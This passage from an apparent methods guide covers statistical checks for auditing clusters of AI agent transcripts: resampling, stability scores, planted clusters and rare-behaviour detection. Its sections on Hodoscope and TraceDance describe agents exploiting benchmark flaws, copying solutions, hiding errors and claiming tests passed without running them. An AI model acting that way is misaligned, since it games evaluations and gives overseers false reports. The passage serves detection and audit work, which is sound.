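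When several responses share a prompt or a task, the auditor should resample whole prompts or tasks. With 1,000 responses to 50 prompts, 20 for each, a bootstrap of single responses has a probability of $0.98^{1000}$, or about two in a billion, of leaving out any given prompt. Almost every resampled dataset therefore contains all 50 prompts, and any cluster that comes from one prompt's wording will keep returning. A bootstrap of prompts leaves out any given prompt 36% of the time, which is closer to what would happen if the auditor had written a different set of prompts.

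Even subsampling whole tasks won't always expose a cluster made up of forty attempts at one task, because an 80% subsample contains either all forty attempts or none. If the cluster scores 0 when it is missing, its average is 0.8, which passes the customary threshold. If those runs are skipped, its average is 1. It's better to compare two halves of the data that have no tasks in common, because all forty attempts are then in one half and the cluster can't appear in the other.

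Overlap is a more general problem with subsampling. Two 80% subsamples of the same data share most of their items, so they agree more than two new datasets would. Averages computed from them, such as the cluster centers in k-means, differ by only about half as much as averages from two independent datasets of the original size.

### Predicting the clusters in the other half

Prediction strength, which Robert Tibshirani and Guenther Walther proposed, splits the data into two halves. The analyst clusters each half separately, then assigns each item in the second half to the nearest cluster center from the first. For each cluster in the second half, the analyst calculates the share of pairs of items that this assignment also puts in the same cluster. The prediction strength is the lowest of these shares, so one unreliable cluster is enough to lower it. A common rule is to choose the largest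 number of clusters, $k$, with a prediction strength of at least 0.8.

For example, suppose a cluster in the second half has 10 members, and the first half's centers put 8 of them in one cluster and 2 in another. Of the 45 pairs of members, $28 + 1 = 29$ stay together, which gives a score of 0.64. This $k$ would fail even if every other cluster scored 1.

Spectral clustering and HDBSCAN do not have centers for assigning new items. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Chang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) recommends training a classifier on the first half's cluster assignments, using it to predict assignments for the second half, and comparing these with the second half's own clusters using the adjusted Rand index. A low score can come from a poor classifier, and von Luxburg warns that it isn't obvious what bias this step introduces.

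### A false split that becomes more stable with more data

None of these scores can show that a split is real. K-means with two clusters will split even points drawn from a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With unlimited data the cut falls at 0, and with $n$ points it falls at a nearby value $t$ that depends on the sample.

K-means puts the cut halfway between the averages of the two halves. Each half has about $n/2$ points and a variance of $1 - 2/\pi$. If the cut stayed at 0, the chance error $e$ in the halfway point would therefore have a variance of $(1 - 2/\pi)/n$. But moving the cut by a small amount $t$ also moves both averages by $2t/\pi$, so k-means keeps adjusting until $t = e + 2t/\pi$. Solving for $t$ gives $t = e/(1 - 2/\pi)$, which has a standard deviation of

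$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 - 2/\pi)\,n}} \approx \frac{1.66}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

Two independent samples have cuts that are $1.87/\sqrt{n}$ apart on average, and only the points between the cuts change sides. The curve's height at the center is 0.40, so the share that changes sides is about $0.75/\sqrt{n}$. The table gives the approximate scores this produces:

| Points in each sample | Change sides | Adjusted Rand index | Jaccard similarity of each half | Prediction strength |
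|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.3% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 5,000 | 1.1% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Both halves of the bell curve count as highly stable clusters by the usual thresholds, and collecting ten times as much data makes the false split look even more stable. Transcripts that vary continuously could get the same scores. R Documentation warns that inflexible clustering methods can produce clusters that are stable but not valid.

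### What stability measures

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál explained this behavior in 2006 with a theorem, summarized by von Luxburg, about an idealized k-means that always finds the best possible solution. Instability is the average share of items that change cluster between two independent samples, after the clusters are matched as well as possible. It falls to zero as the samples grow if only one set of centers minimizes the squared distance for the whole population, but not if several sets are equally good.

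When k-means has a single best solution, the centers from every large sample end up close to it, so any two samples give nearly the same clusters. Suppose instead that the data consist of three identical groups at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and $k$ is 2. K-means has to merge two groups, and the three ways to do so are equally good. Two samples lead to different merges two times out of three, however large they are. If two of the groups move closer together, merging those two becomes the best solution and the result is perfectly stable, although $k$ should still be 3.

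So stability depends on whether the problem has one best answer, which is mostly a matter of how symmetric the data are, not how many groups they contain. Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric. The simulation by Pinto and colleagues fits this explanation, since its false clusters were stable only for the correlated scores, which have a single best cut.

Later work that von Luxburg describes is more encouraging. For k-means with a single best solution, instability shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the constant depends partly on how many points lie near the boundaries between clusters. The constant is 0.75 for the bell curve and zero for two groups with an empty gap between them, because no points lie close enough to the boundary to change sides. High instability therefore suggests that a boundary runs through a crowded region. Low instability is harder to interpret, but at the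 same sample size, a real gap should produce less instability than a bell curve. This is a good reason to compute stability on null data of the same size.

Unlike the idealized version, ordinary k-means can get stuck in a solution that isn't the best one. Von Luxburg calls small shifts of a boundary "jittering" and switches between different solutions "jumping". If k-means splits two well-separated groups into three clusters, it has to divide one of the groups. With a suitable random start, it divides each group in about half of the runs, so the results jump. Von Luxburg suspects that jumping affects stability more than jittering does, and that it makes stability useful for detecting a $k$ that is too large. When $k$ is too small, the results can be stable or unstable, depending on the data.

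Modern software often removes this warning sign. Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off*, note that analysts usually choose starting centers carefully and keep the best of many runs, which makes k-means nearly deterministic. They seldom saw jumping in their experiments. An auditor can recover some of this information by also comparing single runs with different random starts. If those runs often end in different clusterings with almost the same squared distance, other clusterings fit the data nearly as well as the reported one.

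### Consensus clustering

Consensus clustering combines many runs into one table. It clusters repeated subsamples, typically 80% of the items each, and records for every pair of items

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\text{runs in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ share a cluster}}{\text{runs that include both } i \text{ and } j} .$$

In 100 runs with 80% subsamples, a given pair of items appears together about 64 times. If they share a cluster in 48 of those runs, $S_{ij} = 0.75$. Gan and Allen (2022) explain in *Fast and interpretable consensus clustering via minipatch learning* that a perfect table contains only zeros and ones, and that values in between indicate unreliable assignments. The analyst can then cluster the table to get the final groups.

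Analysts often show the table as a heatmap with the items sorted by cluster, so that stable clusters appear as solid blocks. They can also calculate the share of pairs that are ambiguous, called the proportion of ambiguous clustering (PAC). A lower PAC means more stable clusters. *The fitness trade-off between growth and stress resistance determines the phenotypic landscape*, for example, uses 1,000 runs and counts a pair as ambiguous if its value is between 0.1 and 0.9.

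A consensus clustering heatmap can show solid blocks even when the data has no groups. In 2014, Șenbabaoğlu and colleagues ran consensus clustering on simulated data that had none. When k-means divided about 300 points filling a disc into two, three or four clusters, the clusters appeared stable. The researchers had become suspicious because the heatmap for a set of brain tumors showed four crisp blocks, while a plot of the tumors' principal components showed no gaps.

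John, Watson and colleagues (2020) found in *M3C* that PAC is also biased toward large numbers of clusters. On simulated data with one group, the PAC score kept improving up to ten clusters, the most they tried. One likely reason is that with more clusters, more pairs of distant items never share a cluster, and PAC counts those pairs as unambiguous.

M3C, a correction to consensus clustering, simulates null datasets from a single Gaussian with the same correlations between genes as the real data. It runs consensus clustering on each and computes a $p$-value for every number of clusters $k$. Of seven published medical datasets, M3C found no significant structure in two, lupus (lowest $p = 0.15$) and breast cancer (lowest $p = 0.27$), although the original studies had each reported seven subtypes. It supported the original four clusters for brain tumors of the kind that had raised the suspicion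 ($p = 0.00059$). In the other four datasets, it found significant structure but selected a different number of clusters from the original studies.

The two failures do not prove that lupus and breast cancer have no subtypes, because a test can miss weak groups. They also came from studies that used other clustering methods, so they aren't direct evidence of how often consensus clustering misleads people. As with SigClust, a significant result only rules out a single Gaussian. Still, adding null data is a clear improvement, because stability alone cannot show that there is only one group.

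### Requiring instability inside each cluster

Mourer and colleagues address the problem without null data by defining a good clustering as one that is stable as a whole and whose clusters cannot be divided further in a stable way. The second condition rules out a $k$ that is too small, because a cluster containing two real groups will split the same way each time.

They also replace resampling with random noise. With enough data, resampling hardly moves the boundaries, so almost everything looks stable. Noise added to every item keeps pushing points across a boundary in a crowded region, however many points there are. The method clusters the original data and several noisy copies, and averages the adjusted Rand index between them. It then repeats this within each cluster, dividing it into smaller parts. Their score, called Stadion, is the difference:

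$$\text{Stadion} = \text{Stab}_{\text{between}} - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{N_k}{N}\, \text{Stab}_{\text{within}}(k) ,$$

where $N_k$ is the size of cluster $k$ and $N$ the total number of items. A higher score is better.

For the bell curve, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 moves about 9% of the points across the middle, whether there are 500 points or 5 million, and the adjusted Rand index for two clusters is about 0.66. Treating the data as one cluster is always perfectly stable, so one cluster scores $1 - 0.66 = 0.34$. Splitting each half again is almost as stable as the first split, at roughly 0.58, so two clusters score only $0.66 - 0.58 \approx 0.1$, and one cluster has the higher score. For two tight groups at −1 and +1, the same noise moves only about 0.04% of the points across the middle, so two clusters score close to 1 and one cluster scores close to 0.

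The result depends on how strong the noise is, because strong noise merges groups that are close together. Mourer and colleagues therefore compute the score over a range of noise levels, stopping at the level where a single cluster scores best. For features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, they suggest the square root of the number of features as a first guess for the top of that range.

According to R Documentation, however, adding noise to all the points did not perform well in Hennig's 2007 tests. That may be because the software's default noise is very small, scaled to the shortest distances between neighboring points, whereas Mourer and colleagues increase theirs until the clusters break down. For transcripts, it seems sensible both to resample the tasks, which shows whether a cluster depends on a few of them, and to add noise to the embeddings, which shows whether the cluster's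 boundary runs through a dense group of points.

### Varying the analyst's choices

Resampling keeps the analyst's choices fixed, so it can't show whether a cluster comes from those choices. Miller and Alexander varied more than the sample when they tested the clusters in their 30,000 Twitter biographies. For each number of clusters up to 20, they clustered again with 100 different seeds, 100 random samples of 80% of the texts, and 100 random selections of 80% of the embedding's 384 dimensions. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, an index similar to the adjusted Rand index. Agreement remained high throughout, and they concluded that the clusters captured structure in the data.

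The test is weaker than you would expect from the number of reruns, because they all used the same embedding model and clustering algorithm. Dropping a fifth of an embedding's dimensions changes much less than switching models, since the remaining dimensions come from the same training and usually carry much of the same information. The test also didn't compare the results with null data.

The same gap affects their other measure, proportional stability, which follows clusters as $k$ rises. For each new cluster, it takes the largest share of members that came from a single cluster at the previous $k$, then averages these shares. The average was above 0.8 for most values of $k$. But points spread evenly along a line and cut into equal pieces give 0.83 when $k$ goes from 2 to 3 and 0.78 from 9 to 10, so an average near 0.8 is weak evidence that the clusters are real. The values for single clusters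 are more informative. In one cluster, at most 26% of the members came from any single earlier cluster, so an auditor would have little reason to trust it at one particular $k$.

Chang and colleagues vary more of the pipeline at once. For each clustering method and each $k$, their procedure draws two subsamples, picks a random preprocessing pipeline for each, clusters both and computes the adjusted Rand index on the items they share. It then averages the index over many repetitions. The average measures how stable the clusters are under changes in the data and in preprocessing choices, such as how to fill in missing values and whether to use t-SNE.

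They tried this on the chemical composition of 3,286 stars from globular clusters, which are dense groups of stars that formed together, to find globular clusters with a common origin. The most stable result split the stars into two groups, which largely matched the known division between iron-rich and iron-poor stars. Hoping to learn something new, they moved on to the next candidate, k-means with eight clusters. Only four of the eight held up well both when they changed the preprocessing and when a classifier predicted the clusters in held-out stars.

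Reporting four clusters out of eight is good practice, and an audit could do the same. But the evidence for those four is weaker than it looks. One globular cluster supplies 70% of the stars in the most stable of the eight, and another supplies 55% of the stars in a second. Chang and colleagues suggest this may explain the strong scores. Because they resampled single stars, a group made up mostly of one globular cluster would return every time, as would a group made up of forty attempts at one task. Resampling whole globular clusters would have tested their question more directly. They also note that astronomers regard the chemical composition of stars as a continuous range, so the very stable two-way split could be a division of that range rather than a separation between distinct groups.

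### Changing the model under study

Researchers can also test a cluster on another model or checkpoint. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Spectroscopy* with 510 clusters from Pythia-14M, a very small language model. They varied the model's weights around their trained values and, for each of 780,000 tokens in context, measured how the model's loss on that token varied together with each attention head's behavior. They call the resulting list of numbers a susceptibility vector. Tokens with similar vectors formed clusters, such as opening parentheses in function calls or months and seasons.

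Gordon and colleagues tested whether the clusters persisted by recomputing the vectors for the same tokens with five larger models, of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They linked nearest neighbors again and measured each old cluster's conductance, roughly the share of its links that lead outside it. Conductance was well below 1 in every larger model, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens.

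This is decent evidence that the groups do not depend on one model. But random sets are an easy baseline to beat, because many of the clusters consist of one token in similar contexts, and almost any language model would treat those items alike. Comparing the clusters with random sets of the same token in other contexts would test whether the larger models also distinguish between the contexts. The Pythia models also share a training dataset, so agreement between them is weak evidence about other model families.

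Clustering the larger models from scratch gave only 241 to 358 clusters. Most of the patterns had already appeared in the small model, but many of the small model's clusters were missing. Gordon and colleagues suggest that this happens because vectors are harder to estimate in larger models, distances are noisier in more dimensions, and larger models respond to more patterns, which blurs the groups. An old cluster can therefore hold together in a new model even if the algorithm doesn't find it there, so an auditor should report which of these two tests the cluster passed.

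Gordon and colleagues also replaced their way of sampling the weights with plain random noise. The number of clusters fell from 510 to 288, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate groups. They conclude that the noise version is worse because it lost clusters and because it made the attention heads' numbers so similar that a single direction explained 87% of the variation, up from 71%. Without the second reason, the argument would be circular, because any method that failed to find the clusters would count as bad.

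They also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature. This supports those clusters because the two methods work quite differently, although a feature that responds only to one token could match a cluster made of that token. The other clusters could still be real, since the features came from a larger Pythia model and several can be active on the same token.

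### When a cluster survives only some changes

Mixing all the changes together, as Chang and colleagues do, gives a fair overall score but doesn't show which change did the damage. For that, the auditor has to change one thing at a time. The likely explanations differ:

| Change that removes the cluster | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Several solutions are about equally good | Compare their squared distances or other fit scores |
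| Sample of tasks | A few tasks hold the cluster together | Count the distinct tasks and collect more |
| Embedding model | One model picks up topic, format or length, or the other misses the behavior | Test both on pairs with the same behavior and different topics |
| Attribution method | The methods measure different things, or one is unreliable | Delete the highlighted part and see whether the output changes |
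| Clustering algorithm | The group is long, curved or uneven in density | Look at distances and links in the original data |
| Model checkpoint | The model learned or lost the behavior between checkpoints | Check the checkpoints in between |

When only the seed, embedding or algorithm changes, the items stay the same, so the auditor can compute the Jaccard similarity directly. A new checkpoint produces new transcripts, so the auditor can instead run both checkpoints on the same tasks and compare which tasks end up in the cluster. Before comparing, the auditor can rerun the old checkpoint to see how much that list varies by chance.

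Some failures are stronger evidence against a cluster than others. If a cluster disappears with a new seed, there is little reason to call it a distinct group, because the data and the model haven't changed. A cluster that disappears with a different embedding model may still be real if the second model doesn't capture what the members have in common. For instance, an embedding that mainly reflects topic would scatter a group of transcripts in which the agent hides its errors. The auditor then needs a reason to prefer the first embedding other than the fact that it shows the cluster.

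Finding the same cluster at every training checkpoint can be evidence against it. If a cluster supposedly reflects something the model learned late in training, it should be weak or absent in early checkpoints. If it is just as clear in early checkpoints, the tasks or the embedding probably produce it.

Suppose the group of 60 transcripts named "stops early after slow tests" has a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.95 across seeds and 0.85 across samples of tasks, but only 0.20 with a second embedding model. An overall average would look mediocre and hide the fact that only changing the embedding model had a large effect. The separate scores suggest that the group depends on something only the first model picks up. The auditor can look for it by removing one candidate at a time, such as the long build logs, and embedding the transcripts again. If the group disappears when the logs are removed,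 it depended on them.

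## Planting known clusters, and the problem of rare behaviors

The checks so far guard against false clusters, but they don't show how many real behaviors a pipeline misses (its false negatives). Making the checks stricter usually increases that number.

An auditor can't measure the false negative rate for natural behaviors, because that would require a complete list of what the model does. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) call statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, ill-defined in this setting for the same reason. Auditors usually plant known clusters instead and check whether the pipeline finds them.

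### How to plant a cluster

1. Choose several behaviors and plant each at several sizes, such as 5, 10, 20, 50 and 200 transcripts out of 10,000.
2. Vary the strength too. An agent might hide an error in one line of its final report or throughout the transcript.
3. Spread each behavior over many tasks, dates and prompt templates, so that the pipeline can't find it through one of those.
4. Run the whole pipeline with its usual settings, and give the output to someone who doesn't know what was planted.
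5. Match each planted behavior to the most similar cluster. Record what share of the planted items the cluster contains and what share of its members are planted, and report both by size and strength.

Suppose the best match for 10 planted transcripts is a cluster of 30 that contains 6 of them. The pipeline has found 60% of the planted transcripts, but they make up only 20% of the cluster. Someone who opens five of the 30 at random has a 30% chance of seeing no planted transcripts.

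If a language model writes the planted transcripts, they may cluster together because of its style. The auditor can test for this by having the same model write transcripts without the planted behavior. If these land in the same cluster as the planted ones, the pipeline is detecting the model's style.

Showing that a pipeline rarely misses behaviors requires planting many of them. A pipeline that finds all 20 planted behaviors could still have a miss rate of 14%, since at that rate it would find all 20 with probability $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$.

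### Clio and large planted topics

In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) planted topics in synthetic conversations. They chose 20 everyday categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude divide them into narrower subjects and write conversations about each. This produced 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Another 19,488 covered 18 concerning categories, such as cheating at school.

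Their best-known result, 94% accuracy, comes from a supervised reconstruction. Clio summarized the general conversations and grouped them into small clusters without help. The researchers then gave Claude the list of true categories, and Claude assigned each small cluster to the best fit. This put 94% of the general conversations and 84% of the concerning ones in the right category, compared with about 5% for random guessing on the general set. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on concerning conversations partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the synthetic conversations worse.

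The result is good evidence that Clio's summaries preserve the topic and that its small clusters rarely mix topics. It doesn't show that Clio would have found the categories without the list. A pipeline that left every conversation in its own cluster might score just as well, because Claude would only have to sort single conversations into known categories.

In the unsupervised reconstruction, Clio built its own top-level categories. Tamkin and colleagues compared these qualitatively with the true categories and found most of them sensible. Clio grouped most software questions together under a fitting name, but it put many conversations about geopolitics into a category that combined explaining complex topics with troubleshooting technology. This test is closer to a real audit, where nobody knows the true categories, but it has no accuracy figure.

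Both tests used categories of about 1,000 conversations on average, so they provide little evidence about rare behaviors. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns such as a single case of extreme misuse. To protect privacy, Clio normally discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic turns this filter off for safety investigations, but k-means still assigns every conversation to a cluster. If eight unusual conversations end up in a cluster of 100, the cluster's name will probably describe the other 92.

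### SpRAy and groups of ten images

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on much smaller groups. They trained image classifiers on 800 images and used another 200 for validation, with a misleading cue that almost always matched the correct answer. In one dataset, nearly all the smiling faces had an opaque watermark and nearly all the others had a faint one. The exceptions formed minority groups of 8 training images and 2 validation images, which SpRAy had to separate from the images where the cue matched the answer.

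There were four such datasets, each in one version with exceptions in both classes and another with exceptions in only one. The paper reports what share of each SpRAy group was correct. Combining those shares with the group sizes gives the number of exceptions SpRAy found:

| Task and misleading cue | Exceptions in both classes | Exceptions in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
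| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | No usable groups |
| Blond hair; gender | No usable groups | No usable groups |
| Cancer in tissue; a hospital's color cast | 8 of 10, and no usable group in the other class | 9 of 10 |

If the unusable groups are counted as zero, SpRAy found 58 of 120 exceptions, and a real audit would probably find fewer. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew them by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots after trying many settings. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results.

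The watermark result surprised them because SpRAy had found the copyright tag in the horse photographs. But that tag was either present or absent, whereas their watermark was in every image and varied continuously in opacity. Ten images may also be too few to show a consistent pattern unless the cue is very simple.

The gender cue was probably a weaker plant. The classifiers for blond hair got 38% and 41% of test images right in their worst group, compared with 7% and 1% for smiling, so they seem to have relied less on the cue. Missing a behavior that the model barely learned shouldn't count against a pipeline, so the auditor should check that the planted behavior occurs before counting a miss.

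SpRAy sometimes found groups that nobody had planted. It separated out tissue images with a black bar across them, which by chance all belonged to one class, and grouped the blond-hair photographs by background color. The bar and the background color may be real cues, but Delzer and Bender had no correct assignments to check these groups against.

They then tested using SpRAy's groups to correct the classifier. They applied four correction methods, once with the true groups and once with SpRAy's, to four of the planted datasets and one dataset with a natural cue. In the natural dataset, the classifier judged the maturity of ovarian follicles, which tends to go with their size. Accuracy averaged over the groups was lower with SpRAy's groups than with the true ones in 14 of 20 comparisons. The average loss was 2.8 percentage points.

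One correction method reached 79.8% on the follicles with the true groups but only 68.8% with SpRAy's, below the uncorrected classifier's 72.5%. SpRAy's groups also affected which corrected model the researchers chose, because they compared the models' accuracy on validation images that SpRAy had grouped. For smiling faces, the same method fell from 68.7% with the true groups to 57.0% with SpRAy's, even though one of the other leading candidates would have done about as well as the model chosen with the true groups.

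### Benchmarks with known slices

Researchers who study where classifiers fail have planted groups on a larger scale. They call a group of items that share an attribute a slice. In *DOMINO*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. Some slices were rare, making up 1% to 10% of a class. Others involved a misleading cue or many wrong labels. Their method, Domino, found the known slice in 36% of the settings, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods.

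Their score, precision at 10, is the share of the ten best-fitting items in a discovered slice that belong to the true slice. It does not penalize a method for missing most of the true slice, so ten correct items from a slice of 500 would score 100%. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that earlier work mostly reported precision because discovered slices can split or merge the true ones, which makes the share recovered depend on how the researcher matches them. An auditor should choose the matching rule before looking at the results, so that it can't be adjusted to improve them.

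A trained classifier may also have real weaknesses that nobody planted, and it would be unfair to count reporting them as a mistake. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also used simulated classifiers whose errors outside the planted slices were random. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) deals with the same problem by testing every claim. Its benchmark has 351 planted mechanisms in tables of simulated data, and the evaluator can change a variable in the simulation to see whether a claimed effect is real. A correct claim counts toward precision even if it describes an effect nobody planted.

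The best system in that benchmark recovered 51% of the planted mechanisms, and 47% of its claims were correct. In most of its failures, it identified a relevant variable but got the form of the effect or its conditions wrong. Similarly, a pipeline can group the planted items without the reader recognizing what they have in common, so an auditor should record grouping and recognition separately.

Auditors of image classifiers can use dcbench, a public collection of 886 settings with the same three kinds of slice, instead of building their own test. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses it.

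### Hodoscope and known exploits

Researchers can also look for natural behaviors that others have already documented. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) did this in *Hodoscope* with AI agents that had exploited flaws in coding benchmarks. Their tool, also called Hodoscope, splits each agent's run into single actions, and a language model summarizes each action without project-specific details. The tool then embeds the summaries and maps them with t-SNE.

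It doesn't try to draw clusters. Instead, it compares groups of runs, such as runs by different models. If $f_g(p)$ is the density of group $g$'s actions at point $p$ on the map, and there are $K$ groups, the difference is

$$\Delta_g(p) = f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{g'}(p) .$$

A reviewer reads actions from the parts of the map where one group's actions are much more common than the others'. A false patch on the map wastes a few minutes of the reviewer's time, so t-SNE's distortions do less harm here than when an auditor reports the patches as behaviors.

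Hodoscope led the researchers to known exploits on two benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench, without using descriptions of those exploits. It also revealed a new flaw in a third benchmark, Commit0, that let agents copy existing solutions instead of writing their own. When the maintainers fixed it, the scores of five models fell, one from 50.0% to 18.8%. These results are much stronger evidence that the clusters are real than a distinct group of points on a map would be.

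The table shows how many actions a reviewer had to read, on average, to reach the first exploit:

| Benchmark | Exploits, as a share of actions | Hodoscope | HDBSCAN | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 87 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 20 | 91 |

The comparison gave HDBSCAN an advantage, because the researchers used the known exploits to pick its best minimum cluster size for each benchmark. The best sizes were 128, 2 and 256, so no single setting would have worked well on all three benchmarks.

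The figures for Hodoscope are also somewhat optimistic. They count only actions from the group that contained the exploit, and a reviewer of Commit0 would not have known which of its 15 models to start with. Reading a few actions from each model would still be quick. But the exploits were also fairly common, with at least 132 instances in each benchmark. If only 8 of the 26,375 actions in ImpossibleBench had been exploits, a reviewer reading in random order would need to read about 2,900 to reach the first one. Zhong and colleagues warn that such a rare behavior may not form a visible cluster on the map. Comparing groups also loses much of its advantage when every group misbehaves equally often.

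### How thresholds remove small clusters

A stability test can reject a rare behavior even when the clustering algorithm works perfectly. Suppose 8 transcripts form a real cluster, so distinct that HDBSCAN finds it whenever at least 5 of them are present, and the minimum cluster size is 5. A random half-sample keeps each transcript with a probability of one half. The probability that it keeps 4 or fewer is

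$$\frac{1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70}{2^8} = \frac{163}{256} \approx 64\% .$$

HDBSCAN therefore can't return the cluster in 64% of half-samples. If its Jaccard similarity is 1 in the other runs and close to 0 in these, the average is about 0.36, far below the customary threshold for trusting a cluster. Larger clusters and larger samples reduce the problem:

| Members in the full data | Fewer than 5 left in a half-sample | Fewer than 5 left in an 80% sample |
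|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 67% |
| 8 | 64% | 6% |
| 12 | 19% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 4% | Almost never |

If the minimum cluster size is lowered to 3 to match the smaller sample, the cluster of 8 falls below the minimum in only 14% of half-samples. An auditor should do this calculation before calling a small cluster unstable, because a low stability score may reflect only the cluster's size.

Ranking the clusters can also hide rare behaviors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) scores error slices by how informative they seem and multiplies each score by $1 - e^{-N/\tau}$, where $N$ is roughly the number of items in the slice and the user sets $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 50, a slice of 200 items keeps 98% of its score and a slice of 8 keeps 15%. This is sensible for someone fixing common errors, but an auditor looking for rare ones would have to start near the bottom of the list.

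Limiting false discoveries also reduces true ones. When Madras and colleagues added false discovery rate control to several methods of finding behaviors, the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries.

### Ways to find rare behaviors

The easiest remedy is a smaller minimum cluster size, but it gives the auditor far more clusters to check. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) found this trade-off when clustering model-generated DNA sequences to look for copies of training data. Requiring at least 3 members per cluster gave 14,535 clusters, of which 380 contained a copy. Requiring at least 8 gave 888 clusters, of which 85 contained a copy. The stricter rule took about 10 checks per copy found, and each extra copy found under the looser rule took about 46. That may be practical if a language model does the first round of checking.

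**Collecting more data** works if the behavior is not too rare. If 1 in 1,000 transcripts shows a behavior, an auditor needs about 9,200 transcripts for a 95% chance of getting at least 5 examples. The minimum cluster size has to stay the same, because raising it in proportion to the data would cancel the benefit.

**Oversampling** increases the behavior's share of the data. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic selected conversations related to US politics and ran Clio only on those. If 8 of 10,000 transcripts show a behavior and a filter keeps 500 transcripts including all 8, their share rises from 0.08% to 1.6%. The auditor has to guess which transcripts to keep, and must use the original data to estimate how common the behavior is. Running the model again on similar tasks gives new examples, whereas copying the rare transcripts would only create a cluster of near-duplicates.

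**Targeted search** has a language model check every transcript for a described behavior, so it can find examples even if they don't form a cluster. But someone has to know what behavior to describe. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action from one of the known exploits, it described the action as routine. Once it had a description of the exploit, it identified the problem immediately.

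Giving the judges examples had mixed results. The researchers added six exploits found with Hodoscope to the judges' instructions and measured how well each judge ranked cheating runs above honest ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.62 to 0.68, but the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini fell from 0.97 to 0.93. The researchers suggest the examples may have led the stronger model to focus on particular patterns. An auditor who adds examples should therefore test the judge with and without them.

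**Direct review of outliers** means reading the transcripts that HDBSCAN left out of every cluster. K-means assigns every transcript to a cluster, so the auditor can instead read the ones farthest from their cluster's center. This works for behaviors that make a transcript look unusual, but many behaviors don't. When Zhong and colleagues chose actions only for being far apart on the map, reviewers needed 149 actions on average to reach the first exploit in ImpossibleBench, compared with 91 in random order. A random sample is also worth reading. If 1% of transcripts show a behavior, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example.

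### From planted clusters to natural ones

Planted behaviors are usually cleaner than natural ones, because the auditor can describe them in a sentence and gives every example the same cause. A pipeline that misses 8 obvious planted examples will probably also miss 8 subtle natural ones, but finding the obvious ones doesn't show that it would find the subtle ones. The strength of a planted behavior therefore matters as much as the size of its cluster.

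The follicle images are a small example. SpRAy found 70 of the 125 exceptions to the natural cue in one class and 92 of the 114 in the other, or 68% overall. For the planted background brightness, it found 28 of 30, even though the planted groups had only ten images each. Many follicles were close to the boundary between small and large, so the natural groups had no sharp edge. Planting some borderline cases would make a test more realistic.

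Documented natural behaviors avoid some of this artificiality, but people had to notice them first, so conspicuous ones are more likely to be included. *TraceDance* (2026) used real sessions with coding and general-purpose agents to build tests for 28 families of behavior, such as repeating a failed step unchanged or saying that tests passed without running them. The researchers chose recurring families whose instances they could locate from recorded events, so the collection leaves out behaviors that happened once or left no clear trace. It is still useful for testing a pipeline on realistic transcripts.

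An audit that finds nothing alarming should report its recovery rates along with the result. For example, an auditor might write that the pipeline found 18 of 20 planted behaviors when each had 50 examples, but only 3 of 20 when each had 8. Readers can then see that the audit would probably have caught a common behavior resembling the planted ones, but is only weak evidence that rare ones are absent.

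## Checking that a cluster's name fits its members

A cluster can be well separated and reappear in every resample even though its name describes only a third of its members, as with the cluster of Java projects named for slow tests. A name can also be too broad. "Runs into an error" describes every member of many clusters, but also most other failed transcripts. Readers of an audit often see little except the names, so either mistake carries over into their conclusions.

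### How language models write the names

Language models often name a cluster after reading only the few members nearest its center. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, clustered sentences from book reviews and had GPT-4.1-mini choose a category for each cluster after reading the five sentences closest to its center. Researchers name the features inside a model in a similar way. The prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) contains the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, along with a question about what concept or pattern the feature detects. This question presupposes that the feature detects a concept or pattern.

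A cluster's central items make it look more uniform than it is, because they are the members most like each other. Suppose a model names a cluster of 200 items after reading ten central ones, and the name fits all ten but only 30% of the other 190. The name then fits 67 members, about a third of the cluster, but checking it against the same ten items would show a perfect fit.

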